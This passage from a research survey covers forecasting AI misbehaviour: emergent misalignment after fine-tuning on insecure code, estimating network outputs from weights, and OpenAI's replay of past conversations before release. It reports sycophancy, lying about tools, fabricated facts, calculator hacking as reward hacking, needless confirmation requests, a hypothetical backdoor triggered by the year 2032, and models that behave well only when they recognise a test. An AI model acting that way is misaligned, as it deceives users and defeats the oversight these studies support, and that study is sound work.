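Li and colleagues predicted which questions would get the most harmful answers by measuring how similar each question was to the training data. They used the model as it was before the insecure-code training. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of every training prompt and averaged them to get a central point, c. They then recorded the activations x for each new question and calculated

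distance = 1 − (x · c) / (|x| |c|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If c is (1, 0), a question at (0.8, 0.6) has a distance of 0.2 and one at (0.6, 0.8) has a distance of 0.4. The forecast is that fine-tuning will affect the answer to the first question more.

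The researchers tested this on 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and that a model could answer harmfully. They sorted the questions by distance from the training data, divided them into groups of up to 20, and had GPT-5.4 score how harmful the fine-tuned models' answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the Spearman rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern came from the training.

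The figure overstates how well anyone could forecast a single answer. Averaging over 20 questions removes much of the variation between them, and the researchers reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that, for individual questions, activations from before the fine-tuning could explain 20 to 50 per cent of the variance in later alignment scores. This was not a complete forecast, because they needed some scores from the fine-tuned model to fit their formula.

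Distance also failed to predict the effect when Li and colleagues reworded the questions or added random tokens at the end. These changes could greatly alter how harmful the answers were, but the correlation with distance was between −0.23 and +0.07. A more elaborate measure had correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but the researchers had to fit it to the answers of a model that was already misaligned.

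More fundamentally, the distance does not depend on the replies in the training data. If two datasets contained the same requests, one answered with secure code and the other with insecure code, every question would have the same distance from both. Yet only the insecure code causes the effect. Developers can therefore use the method to rank questions by risk once they know that a dataset is harmful, but not to find out whether it is harmful.

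### Which models are affected, and when

The effect of insecure code is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on secure and insecure code and had them complete 240 sentences. For example, one model completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but with a description of a murder after training on insecure code. They ran the training twice for almost every model. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code in both runs, and three more were significantly more misaligned in one run.

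The researchers also tested the models at intervals during training. In the seven runs where the effect appeared, the models had on average learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task at the last test before misalignment became detectable. In five of those runs, stopping at that point would have kept at least 90 per cent of the skill and left no statistically significant difference in misalignment from models trained on secure code, though a small effect could have remained. A developer who stops training when a test finds misalignment is monitoring the model, which requires knowing what to test for.

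Misalignment began earlier with medical data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning about 39 per cent of the task. No stopping point avoided misalignment while keeping 90 per cent of the skill. They suggest this is because the advice was already close to the harmful behaviour they were measuring.

This difference may explain an apparent conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who found that misalignment mostly rose steadily as the training loss fell. They tried several schedules for varying the size of the weight changes, and none let the model learn the task equally well with less misalignment. But they ran that experiment on risky financial advice, which resembles the medical data more than the code.

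Domingues and colleagues disagree with Schreiber and Goldstein about the effect of model size. They built a benchmark to test eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found no clear relation between size and susceptibility. The most affected model had 14 billion weights, although it had also lost some general ability, which may have lowered its scores. The largest model they tested had 70 billion weights, so they could not check for a threshold at 200 billion. The models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that smaller models rarely show the effect.

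Size cannot fully explain the difference. Betley's team found one of its strongest effects in Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 32 billion weights, and Li and colleagues produced the effect with insecure code in four models of about that size. Li's team changed all the weights during fine-tuning, while the other two teams trained only a small set of added weights, which may account for some of the difference.

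The average of 0.00 also hid a change. The benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and expresses each increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 50 to 59 per cent, for example, gives a shift of 0.18. That was the average shift in discrimination after training on insecure code, although the eight original questions had shown no effect. Domingues and colleagues then compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception. The rate on the eight questions correlated strongly (0.84) with the average amount of misbehaviour, but a developer could forecast that rate exactly and still not know that the model had become deceptive. The benchmark used only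 one training run for each combination, so some differences between models may be due to chance.

### Predicting whether a dataset will cause harm

Developers most want to know whether a dataset is safe before they train on it, but checking it for harmful content is not enough. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Imperial College London found higher rates of misalignment when they trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports than on insecure code. Those datasets contain dangerous suggestions. By contrast, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained a model on odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers to Betley's questions were misaligned.

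Superficial features of the data matter too. When Li and colleagues changed the format of datasets but kept the content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples. Much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the replies, and once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again.

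*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) was an early attempt to forecast how training on a dataset would change a model's behaviour. They averaged the activations that the dataset produced in the model before training, then added this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. For a model with 14 billion weights, they forecast unsafe responses in 45.1 per cent of cases after training on secure code and 44.9 per cent after insecure code. The true figures were 47.9 and 45.4, up from 40.8 before training. The forecasts were close, but insecure code did no more harm than secure code, so the test could not show whether the method detects emergent misalignment. They also chose the strength of the added average that gave the best result, which a real forecaster could not do.

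Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, provide a stronger test. They fine-tuned 17 models, using 32 datasets in all, and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. Forecasters then estimated the chance that a given dataset would significantly increase a given misbehaviour in a given model. Each forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher estimate to a case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading language models that read samples of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and most were little better than guessing.

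A system fitted to earlier results scored 0.80. It uses one language model to investigate the dataset and another to rate how strongly and how broadly the dataset encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with the initial behaviour of the model being trained and with how often that misbehaviour had increased in earlier training runs. The researchers tested the system on datasets that were not used to fit it and on models more capable than those that were. When they balanced the test so that half the cases showed an increase, the system was right about 70 per cent of the time. This is accurate enough to help decide which datasets need a trial run, but not reliable enough to replace the trial run.

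This success does not mean that somebody could have made the same forecast in 2024. Chen and colleagues fitted their formula to more than 2,000 earlier outcomes, in effect a track record for a new kind of event. Their system also relies heavily on the rating of how broadly a dataset encourages misbehaviour, which they included because Betley's team had found that narrow training can have broad effects. They have not yet tested whether the system can flag a kind of misbehaviour missing from the earlier outcomes, which would be closer to the problem that forecasters faced before the discovery.

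Training has surprised developers even since then. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had trained some internal models to answer every request, including dangerous ones, so that it could measure their capabilities. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended or noticed.

### Competing explanations

Evans suggests that fine-tuning changes the personality of the assistant that the model portrays. Human writing contains many generally malicious characters, but hardly any who are kind and honest except when they write Python code. A generally malicious assistant may therefore be the easier way to fit the training examples. Soligo and colleagues give this idea some support with their finding that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient.

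Evans reported in a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the effect also appears in models that developers have not yet trained by rewarding answers that people prefer. This counts against another suggested explanation, that fine-tuning on insecure code reverses that training.

Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil personality. When they instructed models to be evil, the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the training data averaged close to zero, compared with −0.75 for models trained on insecure code. But the four models differed widely. In one of them, Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 with the training, so the test does not cleanly separate the effects of instruction and training.

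Li and colleagues' other evidence is stronger. Earlier work had suggested that misaligned models share a pattern of activations, and that removing it could make them safer. Li and colleagues took a model misaligned by training on medical advice and removed its own pattern, which cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. When they instead removed the pattern found in a version of the same model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3 per cent. This suggests that different datasets can produce misalignment in different ways, so a single explanation may not cover every case. Domingues and colleagues point out that the competing accounts make different predictions, but researchers have supported each with different models, data and training methods, and so cannot yet test the accounts against each other.

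## Predicting a neural network from its weights without running it

A developer who wants to know what fine-tuning has done to a model can test it on only a tiny fraction of the inputs it might meet. The weights and architecture determine its output for every input, but nobody wrote the weights for people to read. Some researchers want to use them to work out how a network behaves overall without running it on one input after another. For wide networks with random weights and few layers, they can already get more accurate answers than testing gives for the same amount of computation. Among trained networks, they have matched testing only on those with a few dozen weights.

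### What past behaviour leaves open

Two networks that behave identically in every test can still behave differently afterwards. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes an imaginary model that checks each input for signs that the year is 2032. If it finds none, it behaves as its developers want; otherwise, it does something completely different. Testers could show it invented newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them.

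In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an observer can infer about an agent's behaviour in new settings from its past behaviour alone. An agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. To help the observer, they assumed that the observer can measure the goal and that the agent always takes the action its internal model of the world rates best. They also assumed that this model gives the right effects for every action in the setting where people have watched the agent. The observer does not know what the model implies about other settings.

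Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Good blood pressure, which 40 per cent of patients have, affects how well each treatment works. Among those patients, A succeeds half the time and B always succeeds. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The old observations show how the 40 per cent who already had it respond, but not how the other 60 per cent would respond to either treatment once the drug changes their blood pressure. The AI's model may therefore give A a success rate of anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, and B anywhere from 40 to 100. The observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose, because every observation fits both a model in which B succeeds in 80 per cent of cases and A in 20, and one in which A succeeds in 80 per cent and B in 40.

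An observer can rule out an action only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. Here B's worst result is 40 per cent and A's best is 80 per cent, so the observer cannot rule out A. If 90 per cent of patients had already had good blood pressure, B's worst result would be 90 per cent and A's best would be 45 + 10 = 55 per cent, so the AI would certainly not choose A. Past behaviour is therefore a good guide to behaviour in a new setting when the new conditions were already common in the old one.

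An agent's past behaviour gives no basis for predicting which action it will prefer if the agent learns only that the causes of blood pressure will change, and not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that, for any two actions, one internal model that fits all the observations would make the agent prefer the first as strongly as possible, and another would make it prefer the second. More observations in the old setting cannot help. The same is true if the agent pursues a goal with no known relation to the one the observer measures. Observations from several different settings do narrow the possibilities, and so would any way of reading the agent's internal model directly.

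*The Limits of Phenomenology* (Bar-Yam, 2013) shows how quickly the number of tests grows when every condition has to be tested in advance. If b yes-or-no facts describe the conditions, there are 2^b possible conditions, and a complete record needs an observation for each. A drug trial that has to distinguish patients by 20 such facts, like pregnancy or the use of another drug, needs about a million groups. A written sentence of almost 200 letters carries about 200 bits, which allows about 10^60 different sentences, roughly the number of atoms in 1,000 suns. Chip makers met this problem in the 1990s, when Intel processors with more than 200 pins had faults despite extensive testing. They responded by building chips from modules with fewer connections, which they could test separately. Bar-Yam concludes that studying a complex system requires a model that predicts the untested conditions,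 and that each observation then tests the model.

This count applies to a complete list of responses, which testers rarely need. A sample of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs estimates an average about as well when there are 10^60 possible inputs as when there are a million. Random sampling works much less well for rare failures. As with flight hours, it takes about three billion inputs without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a billion. The inputs must also come from the conditions of actual use, the difficulty Bellot and colleagues describe.

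### From one neuron to the next

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, is trying to estimate a network's average output by reasoning about its weights. If the output is a score that equals 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of catastrophe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that, to succeed, the estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results, for the same amount of computation. Unlike a proof about an ordinary program, the estimate does not have to guarantee anything about every input.

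A single neuron shows why this might work. A common type of neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Suppose the total z follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Calculus gives the average output exactly:

mean of max(0, z) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The standard deviation of the output is √(1/2 − 1/(2π)), or about 0.584. Averaging 10,000 random samples therefore gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.584/√10,000, or about 0.006. One more decimal place would take a hundred times as many samples, while the formula gives as many places as anyone wants with very little computation.

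The next layer is harder to predict because its inputs depend on one another. Suppose z is a standard normal variable, one neuron outputs max(0, z), and another outputs max(0, −z). A third neuron subtracts the second output from the first and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The difference equals z, so the third neuron's true average output is 0.399. A forecaster who treats the two outputs as independent and their difference as normally distributed would estimate 0.329. Including the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, corrects the error.

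If the third neuron instead receives the sum of the two outputs, its input is never negative and so does not follow a bell curve. A forecaster who knows the input's exact mean and variance but assumes a bell curve estimates the neuron's average output as 0.824, when the true average is 0.798. A better estimate needs some description of how the input's distribution differs from a bell curve.

### Wide networks with random weights

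In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extended this reasoning to multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each neuron receives the outputs of the whole previous layer. They drew the weights at random, as developers do before training. Their algorithm uses the weights of one network to estimate its average output for normally distributed inputs.

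The algorithm describes the values in each layer by their cumulants, which are summary statistics. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs. For each layer, it calculates the cumulants of the weighted sums directly from the previous layer's cumulants. It then handles the step that turns negative sums into zero by approximating max(0, z) with the first terms of a series of polynomials. It returns the means of the last layer.

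Leaving out the higher-order cumulants does little harm in a wide random network, because each total adds up so many small contributions that its distribution is close to a bell curve. With n neurons per layer and cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, so doubling the width cuts it to a quarter if K is 2 and to an eighth if K is 3. To achieve this, the algorithm has to handle terms in which the same neuron appears more than once more exactly, because different neurons become less correlated as the network gets wider but a neuron is always perfectly correlated with itself. In a test without this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking with width.

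Their main theorem concerns networks of width n with a fixed number of layers. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough. The algorithm's advantage therefore grows with the width. The proof covers neurons whose response is a polynomial. Since max(0, z) is not a polynomial, the researchers tested that case by experiment. They obtained the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion samples. At a width of 256 and with two hidden layers, their best methods were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the fourth-order versions did worse than sampling.

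These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that on a real computer the algorithms often take longer than sampling, because the team did not seriously try to optimise them for the hardware.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that each neuron output 1 if its total exceeded a high threshold and 0 otherwise. They gave their third-order method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. When the probability is below about 1 in 5,695, guessing zero is more accurate than estimating it from that many samples. The third-order method's typical error stayed below 30 per cent at probabilities a hundred times lower, around 1 in 570,000.

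### A contest on deeper networks

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a contest to improve these methods, because they break down as networks get deeper. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to avoid it entirely. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, scored each entry by its squared error on the last layer, reducing this error score for entries that used less computation than permitted.

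The first phase used random networks with 256 neurons in each of 32 layers, and sampling did better than ARC had expected. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For example, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random inputs with a fixed, evenly spread set and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

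*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, collects measurements of the problems with cumulant methods. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to 1.3 with 32. Small errors in the estimated means passed from layer to layer without fading, so they accumulated. The survey covers only teams that published, and the teams at the top of the table had not published by mid-August.

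Reasoning about the weights still helped when combined with sampling. One team used a quick calculation to sort the neurons into those that almost always output zero, those that almost always pass their total on unchanged, and those that could do either. The responses of the first two kinds can be predicted without sampling, so the team concentrated its samples on the third. Before the discount for computation, this gave the lowest error of any published entry.

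For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of layers. The change reduced L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, which would lower this limit by a factor of 512 for a third-order method (K = 3). *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a third-order entry that stood around tenth on the public leaderboard while using a quarter of the permitted computation. The second phase closed to entries on 17 October, and the accuracy prizes depend on a rerun with networks the entrants have not seen.

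### The matching sampling principle

ARC's larger aim rests on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. According to this conjecture, every network architecture has an estimation method that works from the network's structure and is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. The method needs a suitable explanation of the particular network, which may be about as long as the list of weights and need not be understandable to people.

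Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. If the explanation establishes that the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10^−18. About three million samples would be enough to estimate the three rates, while observing the catastrophe would take around 10^18. Multiplying the rates requires independence, as in Boeing's fault tree, but here the evidence for it has to come from the network's structure.

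ARC calls an estimate of a network's behaviour mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure, although ARC has no formal definition of the term. If a rough argument puts a network's average output at zero, but the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 randomly sampled inputs, someone relying on the sample would estimate the average as about 1. A mechanistic method would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs, because it has no account of the structure that connects them with the rest. To reach an average of 1, it needs an explanation of why the network outputs 1.

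In the first version of the conjecture, an explanation could satisfy the requirement by stating the answer. ARC therefore requires the method to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so the explanation has to describe the network's structure. A more practical version adds that a program should be able to build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

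Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is very ambitious. It implies that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules of chess and the programs' strategies, without having them play. The results for wide random networks support the conjecture in one favourable case. ARC does not know how to match sampling even for narrow or very deep random networks.

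### Why trained networks are harder

Training changes the weights in ways that undermine the method for random networks. The method assumes that the simplest departures from a bell curve matter most, but a trained network may depend on a complicated relationship among a few particular neurons. Suppose that four neurons each switch on or off at random, and a fifth is on whenever an even number of them are on. Any four of the five look independent, so cumulants up to fourth order do not reveal the connection. A layer of 256 neurons has about 8.8 billion groups of five, which is too many for an algorithm to check if nothing indicates which groups matter.

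The Alignment Research Center suspects that an additional explanation could identify the important relationships, and that a program could update this explanation after each training step. It compares this plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. By late 2025, it had made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights was trained, but had not solved that case.

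Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights. Language models are also harder to predict this way because their inputs are ordinary text, whose distribution has no simple formula like that of a bell curve. Developers therefore replay conversations to estimate how often a chatbot will misbehave.

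Experiments on small language models gave a similar result to the contest. Hilton and colleagues tried to estimate how often models with one to four layers would choose a particular rare token. A method that used the models' internal activations beat plain sampling, although it still ran the models on samples. But the best methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then corrected their estimates for this selection.

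### AlgZoo

The difficulty appears even in small networks, such as those in *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The networks ARC has studied most take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these networks has ten weights and only has to find the smaller of two numbers. ARC worked out from the weights that the possible inputs fall into six regions. The network is always right in four of them. In the other two, it compares the numbers using weights that differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so it is wrong on a narrow wedge of inputs. The wedge covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all cases, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Estimating the error rate this accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

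Checking every region is impractical for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Analysing the weights can therefore involve the same rapid growth in the number of cases that Bar-Yam described for tests. For a network with 32 weights that takes three numbers as input, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. Its method was roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes that it more or less understands this network.

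The next network ARC studied closely has 432 weights and 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC could describe what five of the neurons do. One, for example, stores roughly the largest number so far, excluding the latest. These descriptions inspired a handmade network with 22 neurons that is right 99 per cent of the time, but ARC could not use them to estimate the trained network's accuracy adequately. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and small inaccuracies in each description matter more as the neurons become more complex. ARC says that an estimate that matched sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

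### What readable neurons would let someone predict

Two groups have reported that the neurons of large language models are easier to interpret than many researchers had believed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable, contrary to the standard view that they mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

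Such findings could help predict which kinds of input will affect a model's behaviour. In Hilton's example of the model that waits for 2032, a researcher might find three neurons that check different details of a document, such as the name of the president, and see from the weights that harmful behaviour follows if all three are active together. The researcher could then try to remove that behaviour without ever producing a document convincing enough to trigger it.

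Knowing each neuron's main job would not be enough to work out how often the harmful behaviour occurs. Researchers identify a neuron's job from the inputs they have examined, and the neuron may respond differently to other inputs. Many behaviours also depend on a large number of neurons, including some of the 10 per cent without one main job. Even if researchers understood three neurons perfectly, the chance that all three are active together would depend on whether the neurons respond independently or to the same unusual kind of document.

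## Forecasting a chatbot's misbehaviour before release

Nobody can yet calculate from a language model's weights how often it will misbehave, so developers test the model before release. The usual tests can miss a change that users notice within days, as OpenAI found in April 2025. The company has since started running unreleased models on past conversations to produce numerical forecasts of misbehaviour, which it can check after release.

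### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests of behaviour had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff who talk to each model before release felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

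None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's written statement of intended behaviour explicitly discourages it, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. As with the 787 battery, the developers knew about the hazard but had no check that would reveal it.

Another clue was in the training plan, where one change rewarded the model for the kinds of reply that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. The user trial also relied on thumbs-up ratings and preferences. If people tend to approve of flattery, the training will increase it and the increase will look like an improvement in the trial. The good trial result was therefore weak evidence that the training had worked as intended.

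### Replaying past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's newer method. The researchers randomly sample messages that users sent to the current model and cut each conversation off after the sampled message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each kind already on the list, another language model follows fixed written instructions to decide whether each reply is an example. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, so 40 flagged replies out of 200,000 would give a forecast of 20 per 100,000. After the release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

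The researchers studied four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned prohibited or harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. They used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply only to that part of ChatGPT's use.

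For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered a forecast on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a new forecast on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use this second forecast, which was blind but came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

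### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing set of tests, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. It can be compared with the older tests on nine kinds of prohibited content. Over the three launches, the true rate for one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent) and the older tests in 7 (54 per cent). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84 per cent of changes that large.

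Three of the six wrong predictions from the older tests were about extremism. Those tests had found no unsafe replies on that topic from any of the models, so they predicted no change. In the other 10 cases, the simulation was right 9 times and the older tests 7 times, so the simulation's advantage is less certain than it appears from the percentages.

The simulation was less reliable at predicting the rates themselves. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

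| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

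The first three forecasts would have been very useful to a developer. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth.

To compare the methods overall, the researchers scored each forecast with

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies in the sample and K is the number that the grading model flagged. A lower loss is better. The simulation had a lower loss than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher, so overall it did not beat that assumption. This average depends heavily on the most common misbehaviours, because K is larger for them. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have come out ahead.

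The simulation had a lower loss in 8 of the 11 cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before the release which rates will change, so a developer who sees a forecast of a large rise must still decide whether to believe it.

The simulation had a lower loss than the older tests for six of the nine comparable kinds of content. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. Using the forecast they had registered before the release, the difference was not significant.

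OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If a misbehaviour really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times as large.

Emotional reliance, in which a model encourages a user to depend on it in a harmful way, is probably the kind of misbehaviour closest to the GPT-4o failure. The simulation predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the true rate was 32.1. Assuming no change would have given 12.6, so OpenAI would not have foreseen the rise using either method.

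### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This behaviour, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is a form of reward hacking, meaning that a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, about one twenty-first of the true rate of 35.2. Chance cannot explain this gap, because a replay of 200,000 conversations would contain about 70 cases at the true rate, and the forecast corresponds to only three or four.

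A forecast can be wrong because the replayed conversations differ from those people will have with the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the real service closely enough. To separate these two sources of error, the researchers later took users' real conversations with GPT-5.4 and replayed them with the same model. Since the model and the conversations now matched those in real use, any remaining difference from the true rate had to come from the simulated service.

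Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulated service. If the simulation had matched the real service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software ChatGPT uses, and they have since dealt with this. Ord and colleagues would call this a model error. It matters less for predicting whether a rate will rise or fall, because the researchers compared simulated rates for the old and new models, and a distortion that affects both equally cancels out.

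The simulation could still have revealed that calculator hacking existed. The researchers audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1 in hindsight and found the behaviour, which nobody had listed at the time of the real release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. Finding one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the audit would find others.

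### Simulating an agent's tools

An AI agent's work is harder to replay than a chatbot conversation. In one task, an agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times, and the results depend on other systems that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood then, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only network services. They then showed a separate model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitating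 model had none of the extra information, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would give.

This shows that the simulated sessions looked realistic to one model, but not that they predicted misbehaviour accurately. To check accuracy more directly, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself and found rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts for a later model, made from the same kind of internal coding work.

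### Models that recognise tests

Another reason to replay real conversations is that language models can often recognise an ordinary test. A model that behaves well only when it believes somebody is testing it will pass the test and misbehave afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of conversations it takes to be real and in 1 per cent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, the tests will show a rate of

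0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% = 1.09%

or about a ninth of the rate in real use. More tests of the same kind would only measure the wrong number more precisely.

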